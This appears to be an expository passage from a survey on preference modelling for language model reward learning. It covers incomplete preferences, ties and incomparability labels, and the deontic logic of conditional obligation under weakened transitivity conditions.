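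Mixing is easier to justify when people with consistent preferences disagree, as the three flatmates do over dinner. The equilibrium policy picks each dish a third of the time, so everyone gets their favourite equally often, while any fixed choice would leave two of the three preferring the same alternative. If the model were told who was asking, it could instead pick that flatmate's favourite every time. Liu and colleagues say that diversity matters most when a prompt asks for an opinion. On a factual question, a policy that switches between conflicting answers will sometimes be wrong.

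A user who asks once also sees only one response, not the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose the model follows the equilibrium of the three-response example, and we offer people the most popular alternative to whatever it produced. On average, 70% would accept. If the model always answered C, only the 60% who prefer B would accept, so fewer people would want a different response, even though a rival that always answered B would win 60% of comparisons. The equilibrium protects against a rival that has to choose its response before seeing the model's, but it doesn't minimise the chance that a user who has read the response would prefer another.

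## What happens when people cannot rank two responses?

All the methods so far, whether or not they fit a single reward, start from the share of people who choose one response over another. A share of 50% can mean that people find the two responses equally good, that half firmly prefer one and half the other, or that nobody could decide and everyone guessed. In the last case people's preferences are incomplete, and economists have long disputed whether such gaps are real or people just haven't thought hard enough.

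### A small improvement that settles nothing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their expected utility theorem, meaning that a person always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally desirable. But they conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can do neither. Aumann (1962) developed a theory for such people in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like some of the others, it describes people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

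The usual argument that gaps in people's rankings are real is the small-improvement test. Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. One response is blunt and lists every fault, while the other is kind and mentions only the main one. A rater thinks neither is better. We then revise the blunt response slightly, correcting a misquoted line and cutting a jibe. The rater prefers the revised version to the original, but still thinks it is neither better nor worse than the kind response.

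She could not consistently say this if she had found the blunt and kind responses equally good. The revised response is better than the blunt one, so by transitivity it would be at least as good as the kind one. If the kind response were also at least as good as the revised one, the blunt response would be too, but she has said that it is worse. The revised response would therefore have to be strictly better than the kind one, which she denies.

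No single reward function reproduces her three verdicts. The revised response needs a higher reward than the blunt one, so the kind response can't have the same reward as both. Whatever reward we give it, it scores above the blunt response, below the revised one, or both.

She may instead have a complete ranking but miss small differences. Suppose she notices only differences of more than 5 points, and the blunt, kind and revised blunt responses are worth 10, 14 and 18 points to her. She then notices the 8-point gap between the two blunt versions but neither 4-point gap. A second revision can test this explanation. If she clearly prefers the twice-revised response to the revised one, each revision added more than 5 points, so the twice-revised response is worth more than 20. The kind response is worth at most 15, because she couldn't rank it against the original. She should therefore prefer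 the twice-revised response to the kind one. If she still can't rank them, a fixed threshold doesn't explain her answers.

She may also lack information. If she doesn't know how the writer takes criticism, one response may be better for him, but she can't tell which. Finding out how he takes it would settle the matter, but it wouldn't help someone who knows all the facts and is unsure how to weigh honesty against encouragement.

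### Telling indecision from indifference

Economists often infer preferences from choices, but someone who has to choose will pick an option even without preferring it. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can still distinguish a person who can't decide from one who is indifferent.

A rater's choices can show whether she is indifferent between two responses or unable to rank them. Suppose she marks every response she would be content with. She marks both when offered a blunt response and a kind one. When a revised version of the blunt response is added, she marks the kind and revised responses but drops the blunt original, because the revision is better. If she were indifferent between the blunt and kind responses, she would have kept both or dropped both. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition of rational choice.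 The axiom requires that if she accepts the blunt response when the kind one is available, she also accepts it from any larger set in which she accepts the kind one. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the axiom. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, Indecisiveness, Experimentation, and Stochastic Choice*, extend the method to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next.

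To use the method, researchers need to know which other options a person would have accepted. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. A randomly drawn menu determined their reward. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random item, and anyone who now wanted an item they had not chosen lost some cash. From menus of two, people chose both options 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to a complete and transitive ranking, and 83% of these rankings contained at least one tie.

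Ties are therefore common, and researchers shouldn't read every missing preference as incomparability. But the design assumes that people choose every option only when they are indifferent between them. A person who chose both options because she couldn't compare them would look indifferent or inconsistent.

### How often people cannot decide

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the most direct numbers. In their online experiment, over 1,300 people considered gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A gamble might pay $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers, then paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Participants could say they were indifferent or did not know. The estimate left out pairs they could not rank,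 so they had no reason to guess.

In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they could not rank a pair of gambles. They said this in only about 7% of their comparisons, or about 3% of all comparisons in the sample. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who were undecided at least once rose to 76%.

People took longest when they gave undecided answers, and they tended to give them when the gambles were far apart. If they had simply been indifferent, one would expect the gambles to be similar. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were undecided mostly because they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take, and less because they lacked information. Among people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% were still undecided at least once, compared with 43% of the others. Stating the exact probability hardly changed the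 results.

The same people judged the pairs again without the option of declining to rank them. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often, and pairs they had called equal or unrankable accounted for about a third of these violations. When forced to choose, 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference. The researchers interpret this as incompleteness that people don't report or don't notice, but they accept that some reversals may be errors or changes of mind. People reversed themselves most often on the pairs that others most often declined to rank, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

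Several other experiments point the same way:

- Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, let some participants put off choosing. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of those who did so and were not fully consistent better than ordinary rational choice did.
- Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. They ruled out mistakes as the explanation.
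- Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, report choices under uncertainty that even flexible models of complete preferences often can't explain.

Most of this evidence concerns gambles, and none concerns responses from language models. Two responses can differ in many more ways than two gambles, so raters may be undecided more than 3% of the time, but these experiments can't show how often.

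### Several utilities instead of one

If one score can't represent incomplete preferences, several scores can. Efe Ok studied such representations in 2002, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, extended them to gambles in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2004. The person has a set U of utility functions, and

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

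If one function is higher for the first option and another is higher for the second, the person can't rank the two. For gambles, each u(x) becomes an expected utility. Dubra and colleagues prove that any preference over gambles has such a representation if it meets the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of responses does. Aumann's earlier attempt had a gap, and his correction (Aumann 1964), published under the same title, replaced one theorem with a version that requires stronger conditions.

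Two utilities, one for accuracy and one for kindness, are enough for the comments on the short story.

| Response | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 2 |
| Revised blunt | 11 | 5 |
| Kind | 2 | 8 |

The revised response scores higher than the blunt one on both utilities, but neither scores higher than the kind response on both, so the table reproduces all three judgments. The utilities could represent separate qualities, or they could represent several ways of weighing the same qualities when the rater isn't ready to reject any of those weightings.

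A set of utility functions can't represent a cycle, however. Each function ranks the responses transitively, so a preference relation that requires all of them to agree is also transitive. The three-response example needs one of the methods in the previous section, but those methods can't represent a pair of responses that people are unable to rank.

With several utilities, training also no longer has a single quantity to maximize. A policy that always gives the blunt response averages 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, one that always gives the kind response averages 2 and 8, and an even mixture averages 5 and 5. None of these policies scores at least as well as another on both utilities, so a developer who wants one policy must still decide how to weigh the utilities or complete the ranking some other way.

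### Forcing a choice or discarding the pair

Developers have mostly avoided the problem when collecting labels. They can make the rater choose, offer a "tie" button, or drop pairs the rater can't rank.

A forced choice does little harm if undecided raters guess and nobody compares the two responses with anything else. The votes split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model gives both responses the same reward. Adding a third response can lead the model to give them different rewards. Suppose people judge all three pairs equally often, choose the revised response over the blunt one 90% of the time, and split evenly between the kind response and each of the others. The revised response then wins 70% of its comparisons, the kind one 50% and the blunt one 30%. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.58 for the revised response, 0 for the kind one and −0.58 for the blunt one.

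| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Revised over blunt | 90% | 76% |
| Revised over kind | 50% | 64% |
| Kind over blunt | 50% | 64% |

The fitted reward model understates the one clear preference and adds two that are not in the data. If the policy starts out giving each response equally often and is trained with a penalty of β = 0.1, it ends up giving the revised response 99.7% of the time. It almost never gives the kind response, although people were evenly split between the kind and revised responses.

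Undecided raters may not guess at random either. If 70% of them pick the longer response, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 points higher. With β again at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the longer response by almost 5,000.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment in which the form of the question changed which option people seemed to prefer. People compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people were asked to choose, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete one. The psychologists who ran the study had predicted this, on the theory that people give the most prominent criterion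 more weight in a direct choice. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that many people have no clear preference in such cases until someone asks them. When raters compare responses, the prominent quality might be a confident tone or neat formatting, and forced choices would then exaggerate its importance.

Discarding a pair that raters decline to rank avoids recording a guess, but the reward model still scores both responses. The difference between their scores is inferred from other comparisons, as it would be if nobody had judged the pair, so the raters' refusal to rank it has no effect on the result.

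### Ties

Some models give ties a probability of their own. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, recommend one that Rao and Kupper introduced in 1967:

P(x over y) = e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + θ · e^(r(y))).

Exchanging x and y in the formula gives the probability that y is preferred to x, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If θ is 1, ties never occur and this is the Bradley–Terry model. If θ is 2, two responses with equal rewards tie a third of the time. The chance of a tie falls to 27% when their rewards differ by 1 and to 7% when they differ by 3.

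Liu, Ge and Zhu also work out what a reward model learns if people follow this model but have to choose, and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. Each response then gets half the ties, which makes the weaker one look better than it is. With θ at 2, a true reward difference of 1 shrinks to 0.90. The difference can never shrink by more than log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 here. The order of the rewards stays the same, but the differences between them determine how far training moves the policy. In their experiments, models trained with ties did better, but the tie labels came from language models. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human data as the main limitation of their work.

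This model doesn't capture incomparability, because a tie in it means that two rewards are close. Log θ acts as the rater's threshold, since people choose x over y more than half the time only when x's reward exceeds y's by more than log θ. With a large enough θ, the model can place the kind response midway between the blunt and revised ones and predict mostly ties with both. But if a second revision clearly improves on the first, the model can't predict mostly ties between the kind response and all three others, just as the fixed threshold couldn't account for those ties.

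An undecided answer doesn't by itself prove that two options are incomparable. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lets people answer that they are indecisive between two items, but assumes that each person still has a single underlying utility and that other considerations sometimes keep them from choosing.

If raters use a "tie" button for pairs they can't compare, their answers can also look irrational. In the story example, the rater would mark the blunt and kind responses as equal, the kind and revised ones as equal, and the revised one as better than the blunt one. These answers violate transitivity, although her preferences don't.

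*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* (Tyumeneva and Vergeles, 2021) reports a questionnaire study in which students compared reasons for studying, such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma and meeting friends. One group had to say which reason mattered more, and another could also answer "equally important".

| | Forced choice | With "equally important" |
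|---|---|---|
| Students | 250 | 94 |
| Triples of reasons that violated transitivity | 5% | 4% |
| Highest rate for one student | 44% | 55% |
| Students with no violations | about 60% | about 60% |
| Rate expected from random answers | 25% | 52% |

Tyumeneva and Vergeles had expected the extra option to reduce violations if these came from pairs that were too close to rank. The rate hardly changed, so they concluded that people who had trouble deciding which reason mattered more now had trouble deciding whether two reasons were equal. The students with violations were also the main users of the extra option.

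The two rates measure different things, though. With two possible answers, only a cycle violates transitivity. With three, 14 of the 27 possible patterns do, and only two of those are cycles. Cycles may have become much rarer while new kinds of violation took their place. The groups also consisted of different students. The instructions told people to answer "equally important" if the reasons mattered equally and they really could not decide, which invites undecided students to report a tie. The study shows that adding such a button doesn't remove violations, but it doesn't show how many of them come from incomparability.

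### A fourth label

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a rater who compares x and y answer that x is better, that y is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Their theory covers sequences of actions in general, including responses. To support giving incomparability its own label, they cite two findings from consumer psychology. Tversky and Shafir (1992) showed that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict, and Dhar (1997) showed that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive.

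The model assumes d objectives, such as accuracy and kindness, with a utility for each. If δ₁, …, δ_d are x's leads over y on the objectives (negative where x is behind), Drago and colleagues want any model of the rater to meet three requirements:

- If x is far ahead on every objective, "x is better" is the most likely answer, and likewise for y.
- If there is no difference on any objective, "equally good" is the most likely answer.
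- If x is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others, "incomparable" is the most likely answer.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score:

x is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
y is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
equally good: a
incomparable: b + g · spread

The spread is the square root of the sum of (δᵢ − average δ)², so it is large when the objectives disagree. The constants a and b set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and g sets how strongly disagreement affects her choice. Each answer's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four answers. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's older model of ties. If ties are also removed, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

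With a = 1, b = 0 and g = 0.5, the utilities from the story example give these probabilities:

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and kind | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Revised and blunt | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Revised and kind | 22% | 0% | 3% | 75% |

The model thus reproduces the small-improvement pattern. With two objectives, it meets the three requirements for any positive g, as long as a is positive and b is not. But if g is above 0.71, the model can classify two responses as incomparable even though one is better on both objectives, and if g is below 0.71, a large enough lead on one objective outweighs any loss on the other. When g is 0.5, a lead of more than 35 points in accuracy makes up for a deficit of 6 in kindness. With four or more objectives, no value of g both meets the requirements and ensures that a response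 ahead on every objective is more likely to be classified as better than as incomparable.

#### Why the loss cannot be convex

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, so a search for its lowest point can't get stuck at a higher local minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the three requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

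They trace the problem to a symmetry. If x and y are incomparable, so are y and x. "Incomparable" must therefore be likely both when x leads by 6 on accuracy and trails by 6 on kindness, and when the leads are reversed. Halfway between these cases, the responses don't differ on either quality. A convex loss is never higher at the halfway point than the average of its values at the two ends, and a lower loss means a higher probability. So if "incomparable" has a probability of 94% at both ends, its probability must be at least 94% in the middle, where "equally good" is supposed to be the most likely answer.

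This settles every case in which "incomparable" gets more than half the probability at the ends. It could also be the most likely of the four answers with, say, 40%. That case needs a longer argument, which assumes that no answer ever has zero probability:

1. Follow the line along which x gains on some objectives exactly what it loses on the others. The loss for "incomparable" stays bounded in both directions. A convex curve that does so is flat, so the answer has the same probability c all along the line.
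2. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than c, so c is less than half. Far out, it must be less likely than c. A convex loss that rises on both sides rises without limit, so the probability of "equally good" goes to zero at both ends.
3. The answers "x is better" and "y is better" then share 1 − c between them at each end. Neither can exceed c, so each keeps at least 1 − 2c, which is positive. Their losses are therefore bounded too, and their probabilities are also constant along the line.
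4. If three of the four probabilities never change, the fourth can't change either. But "equally good" had to be likely in the middle and vanish at the ends, which is a contradiction.

Non-convexity matters less in practice for language models, because fitting a neural network is a non-convex problem even with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It matters more for the simple models that Drago and colleagues analyse, whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. If the search finds the best fit, the predicted answer probabilities approach the rater's true ones as data accumulate. If it stops at a worse fit, their bound on the error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but finding it for three is an open problem.

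#### What the answers can identify

Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the utilities. They determine the sum of the utilities up to a constant, but the conflict between objectives only up to scale, because a larger g with milder conflict predicts the same answers. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which utility belongs to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well, because the model uses only the sum and spread of the leads. For example, leads of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as leads of 1, 1 and −2, so the model predicts the same answers in both cases, even though the response wins on one objective in the first and two in the second.

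The policy that maximises the sum of the true utilities is always recoverable. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three objectives, this guarantee is only approximate for very uneven weightings, and Drago and colleagues say that the guarantees become vacuous with more than three.

Under these formulas, when the rater states a preference, the odds of x over y are e^(δ₁ + … + δ_d), which is the Bradley–Terry model with the sum of the utilities as the reward. If raters behave as the formulas assume, a developer who discards every tie and every incomparable pair can still learn that reward correctly, but from less data. The fourth label helps a developer who wants to know where objectives conflict, perhaps to offer users a blunter or a kinder model. It doesn't help with cycles, because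 stated preferences still follow a single sum.

Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. They consider this a mild assumption because the developer can tell raters which criteria to use. But the comments on the story might also differ in ways that nobody listed in advance, such as length, humour and originality. Finding the smallest number of utilities that fits a given set of incomparable pairs is computationally intractable in general.

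The theory also covers only incomparability that comes from conflicting objectives. Drago and colleagues recognise that people may decline to rank a pair because the question is ambiguous or information is missing, but they leave those cases aside. Their one experiment illustrates the theory in a simulated grid world. With human raters, someone torn between honesty and kindness would give the same "cannot rank" answer as someone who had not understood the story.

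## Which weaker forms of "at least as good as" does deontic logic study?

Sets of utilities allow gaps and preference models allow cycles, so each method gives up one part of a complete and transitive ranking. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, logicians have studied a range of relations that fall between such a ranking and no order at all. There, "at least as good as" compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be.

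### Duties that follow a broken duty

Simple systems of deontic logic sort worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world. These systems have trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once somebody has violated another obligation. In James Forrester's well-known example from 1984, nobody should commit murder, but a murderer should at least kill gently. Every world with a murder is unacceptable, so these systems can't rank gentle murders above brutal ones.

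An older example comes from Roderick Chisholm. Osherson and Weinstein (2014) retell it in *Deontic modality based on preference*:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

The four statements seem compatible, but the usual way of writing them in symbols produces a contradiction. The first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while the last two imply that he ought not to. The usual logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations.

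Reading "q is obligatory given p" as "it ought to be that if p, then q" causes trouble, because the second statement is equivalent to "it ought to be that if not q, then not p". In an example from Osherson and Weinstein, someone thinks that Social Security revenues ought to rise if life expectancy does. On this reading, they must also think that life expectancy ought not to rise if revenues don't.

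The other reading is "if p, then it ought to be that q". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. One of p and not-p is always false, so any q would be obligatory either given p or given not-p. Most deontic logicians therefore treat conditional obligation as a basic notion rather than building it from simpler ones.

Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1973 gave it a meaning by ranking the worlds from better to worse:

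q is obligatory given p when all the best p-worlds are q-worlds.

A p-world is a world where p is true. q is permitted given p if at least one of the best p-worlds is a q-world, and forbidden given p if none is. An unconditional obligation depends on the best worlds among all worlds.

Suppose that in the best world Jones goes and tells his neighbours, in the second best he stays at home and doesn't tell them, and the other two possibilities are worse. He ought to go, because he goes in the best world. If he goes, he ought to tell them, because he does so in the best world where he goes. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them, because he doesn't in the best world where he stays. All three duties hold and remain consistent when he stays at home, because the duty not to tell them applies only if he stays.

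The ranking handles exceptions less well. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) discusses an objection by John Horty. Suppose diners ought not to eat with their fingers, but ought to do so if the host serves asparagus. Then nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds. If one of those worlds contained asparagus, it would also be among the best asparagus worlds, where diners do use their fingers. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, so serving it is forbidden under the ranking, merely because it is an exception to a rule. Horty prefers to reason from an explicit list of norms, while Parent keeps the ranking and adds a second one that orders worlds by how normal they are.

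### Three meanings of "best"

If the ranking is complete and transitive, and the number of worlds is finite, it is clear which worlds are best. Otherwise the word has at least three possible meanings. Among the p-worlds, a world is

- *maximal* if no p-world is strictly better than it;
- *optimal* if it is at least as good as every p-world;
- *strongly maximal* if it is maximal and so is every p-world that a chain of equally good p-worlds connects to it.

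The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed strong maximality so that, if two options are equally good, either both count as best or neither does.

*On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent, 2024) uses three worlds to show how the definitions differ. World x is strictly better than y, y and z are equally good, and x and z are incomparable. This relation is not transitive, since x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z.

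| World | Maximal | Optimal | Strongly maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | No | Yes |
| y | No | No | No |
| z | Yes | No | No |

Nothing is strictly better than z, so z is maximal. But z is exactly as good as y, which is worse than x, so z is not strongly maximal. No world is optimal, because x and z can't be compared.

The choice of definition changes what is obligatory. Suppose q is true only in x. Then q is obligatory under strong maximality but not under maximality, where z is also among the best worlds. Under optimality there are no best worlds, so every statement is trivially true in all of them, and everything is obligatory, including both q and not-q.

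Parent also gives a more concrete case, in which a trip to Australia with a $100 bonus is strictly better than the same trip without it. The trip without the bonus includes a visit to the dentist, and across a series of worlds the filling hurts slightly more each time, until the pain is excruciating. Nobody could notice the difference between neighbouring worlds, so they are equally good. One could argue that the last world is too different from the trip with the bonus to compare straightforwardly. If so, the last world is maximal, and it is false that one ought to take the trip with the bonus. Strong maximality excludes the last world because a chain of equally good worlds connects it to the trip without the bonus.

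When the relation is complete, the maximal worlds are also the optimal ones. When it is transitive and each world is at least as good as itself, the maximal worlds are also the strongly maximal ones. Maximality suits incomplete relations better than optimality does. Among the comments on the short story, the kind one and the revised blunt one are both maximal, but none is optimal.

### Four conditions weaker than transitivity

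Donald Davidson and John Broome, among others, hold that "at least as good as" is transitive by its meaning. Some moral philosophers reject transitivity altogether. Economists have proposed weaker forms of it, and Parent's 2022 extended abstract *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms* defines four of them. Below, "x beats y" means x is strictly better than y.

- *Quasi-transitivity:* if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The three worlds in the table above meet this condition, because only one of them beats another.
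- *Suzumura consistency:* if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from x to y, then y does not beat x. For example, x beats y and y beats z, but x and z are incomparable.
- *Acyclicity:* if a chain of worlds, each beating the next, leads from x to y, then y does not beat x. For example, x beats y and y beats z, but x and z are equally good.
- *Interval order:* every world is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w or z is at least as good as y. For example, someone who dislikes sugar compares three cups of tea, each slightly sweeter than the one before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the third.

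The last condition gets its name from representing each cup by an interval on a scale of quality, such as 4 to 6 for the first, 2 to 5 for the second and 1 to 3 for the third. One cup is better than another if its whole interval lies higher, and two cups are equally good if their intervals overlap. The rater who noticed only differences of more than 5 points is a special case in which all the intervals are 5 points long. An interval order is always complete, because applying the condition to "x is at least as good as x" and "y is at least as good as y" shows that x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x.

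The next table lists which conditions each example meets, assuming that every world is at least as good as itself.

| Example | Transitive | Interval order | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y are incomparable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x beats y; y and z are equally good; x and z are incomparable | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x and y are equally good, as are y and z; x beats z | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
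| x beats y; y beats z; x and z are incomparable | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| x beats y; y beats z; x and z are equally good | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| x beats y; y beats z; z beats x | No | No | No | No | No |

The majority preferences in the three-response example have the pattern in the bottom row, so they violate all the conditions.

A few implications hold in general:

- *Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity.* Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Then x is at least as good as z. If z were also at least as good as x, it would be at least as good as y, which it isn't.
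- *Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency.* Any chain of "at least as good as" from x to y shrinks to a single step, so y cannot beat x.
- *An interval order is quasi-transitive.* Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but z is at least as good as x. Since y is at least as good as itself, either z is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. Both are false, so x must beat z.
- *Quasi-transitivity and Suzumura consistency each imply acyclicity.* With quasi-transitivity, a chain of strict steps shrinks to one. With Suzumura consistency, no cycle contains even a single strict step, so none can consist entirely of them.

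Transitivity and the interval order condition each imply quasi-transitivity, and therefore acyclicity. No other implications hold, and the table has a counterexample to each.

Economists introduced quasi-transitivity and acyclicity to escape Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which assumes a transitive relation. Suzumura consistency guards against a "money pump", a series of trades that returns a person to the option she started with but leaves her poorer. The tea drinker is vulnerable to one because she will swap the first cup for the second and the second for the third, noticing no difference, and then pay to get the first cup back. According to Parent, Walter Bossert considers Suzumura consistency exactly what is needed to prevent money pumps. But the protection depends on people refusing to swap incomparable options. In the fourth row of the table, someone might accept z in place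 of x because neither seems better, then pay to move from z to y and from y to x.

The tea example also shows a weakness of strong maximality. The three cups form a chain in which neighbouring cups are equally good, but the third cup is worse than the first, so none of them is strongly maximal.

### What each condition adds to the logic

Each kind of relation makes certain general principles about obligation true. A logic for that kind should be sound, meaning that it proves only those principles, and complete, meaning that it proves all of them. Completeness of a logic is unrelated to completeness of a relation, which means that any two options are comparable.

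System E, introduced by Lennart Åqvist, is the weakest known logic of this type, according to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), and places no conditions on the betterness relation. Under one axiom of E, if q is obligatory given both p and r, then "if r, then q" is obligatory given p alone. Another axiom makes p obligatory given p, since all the best p-worlds are p-worlds. Philosophers have debated this axiom because it makes stealing obligatory given that one steals.

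Stronger systems add further principles:

- *D\*:* no possible circumstance makes both q and not-q obligatory.
- *Cautious monotony:* if someone fulfils one obligation, the other obligations that held in the same circumstances remain in force.
- *Disjunctive rationality:* if something is obligatory given p or q, then it is obligatory given p alone or obligatory given q alone.
- *Rational monotony:* if someone does something merely permitted, the obligations that held in the same circumstances remain in force.

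Adding D\* to E gives system F. Adding cautious monotony, disjunctive rationality or rational monotony to F gives three further systems, each stronger than the one before. The strongest, which Åqvist called G, is the logic of complete and transitive relations, provided that every p-world is either a best p-world or worse than one.

#### Why transitivity can make no difference

Under maximality, E is sound and complete for all betterness relations. Earlier work by Lou Goble and others had found that it is also sound and complete for the transitive ones, so requiring transitivity adds no new principle. Parent points out that the same must hold for quasi-transitive, Suzumura-consistent and acyclic relations. Each of these classes includes every transitive relation, so any principle that holds throughout the class also holds for the transitive relations, and E already proves all such principles.

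Any relation, even a cyclic one, can be replaced by a transitive one that yields the same obligations. Simplified a little, Goble's construction gives each world y its own group. The group contains y and, above it, an endless series of copies of each world that beats y in the original relation. Each copy is better than the one before it in its series. Worlds in different groups are incomparable.

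A copy in an endless series is never maximal, because the next copy beats it. World y is maximal among the p-worlds of the new model exactly when no p-world beat it in the old one. The best p-worlds are therefore of the same kinds as before, so the same things are obligatory. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, the new model has one group with copies of x above y, another with copies of y above z, and a third with copies of z above x, so the cycle is gone. If models may contain infinitely many worlds, we therefore can't tell from obligations and permissions alone whether the underlying relation is cyclic.

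Similar results hold for stronger systems. F corresponds to relations under which there is a best p-world whenever p is possible. The system with cautious monotony corresponds to relations under which every p-world is best or worse than a best one. In both cases, requiring the relation to be transitive, or to meet any of the three weaker conditions, does not change the system. Parent proves the same for strong maximality.

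#### What changes with finitely many worlds

Goble's construction needs infinitely many worlds, and with finitely many, some of the conditions do make a difference. If the relation is acyclic, a sequence of p-worlds, each better than the one before, must eventually end because no world can recur. So there is always a maximal p-world, and D\* holds under maximality.

Cautious monotony requires a stronger condition. In the fourth row of the table, x beats y and y beats z, but x and z are incomparable. Only x is maximal, so it is obligatory to avoid y and to bring about x. But once y is ruled out, z is maximal too, because only y beat it, so it is no longer obligatory to bring about x.

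Quasi-transitivity excludes this, since the world at the end of a climb then beats the one at the start. Every p-world is therefore either maximal or worse than a maximal one. Suppose q and r are both obligatory given p, and let w be any maximal world among those where both p and q hold. If a p-world beat w, some maximal p-world would beat it too. Since q is obligatory given p, q would hold in that maximal p-world, so w couldn't be maximal among the worlds where both p and q hold. Hence w is maximal among all the p-worlds, and r is true in it.

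Disjunctive rationality can fail even when the relation is transitive. Suppose a donor wants to give a painting to a museum or a hospital and can't rank the two. Delivering on time is slightly better than delivering late, but not by enough to settle which gift is better. The red van would reach the hospital on time but the museum late, and the blue van would do the opposite. If the donor can use either van, the best outcomes are the hospital with the red van and the museum with the blue one. Both deliveries are on time, so delivering on time is obligatory. But if the donor must use the red van, a late gift to the museum is no worse than an on-time gift to the hospital, so delivering on time is not obligatory. The same is true if the donor must use the blue van.

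In an interval order this can't happen. Suppose r is obligatory given p or q, but some maximal p-world u and some maximal q-world v are not r-worlds. Then neither u nor v is maximal among the p-worlds and q-worlds together. Some world beats u, and it must be a q-world because u is maximal among p-worlds. Likewise, some p-world beats v. Whichever of these two winners has the interval with the higher lower end beats both u and v. This contradicts the maximality of v among q-worlds if the winner is the q-world, and of u among p-worlds if it is the p-world.

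Parent proves that F with disjunctive rationality is exactly the logic of finite interval orders under maximality. Because the proof uses finite models, it covers individual formulas but not infinite sets of premises. It also gives a procedure for deciding in finitely many steps whether a formula is a theorem.

Rational monotony still fails in an interval order. The first and second cups of tea are maximal, so the third is forbidden, and restricting oneself to the second and third is permitted. Given that restriction, the third cup is no longer forbidden, because only the first is better than it. Under strong maximality, the logic of finite interval orders is the stronger system G, which includes rational monotony, as long as there is always a strongly maximal world, a requirement the three cups don't meet.

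#### What changes under optimality

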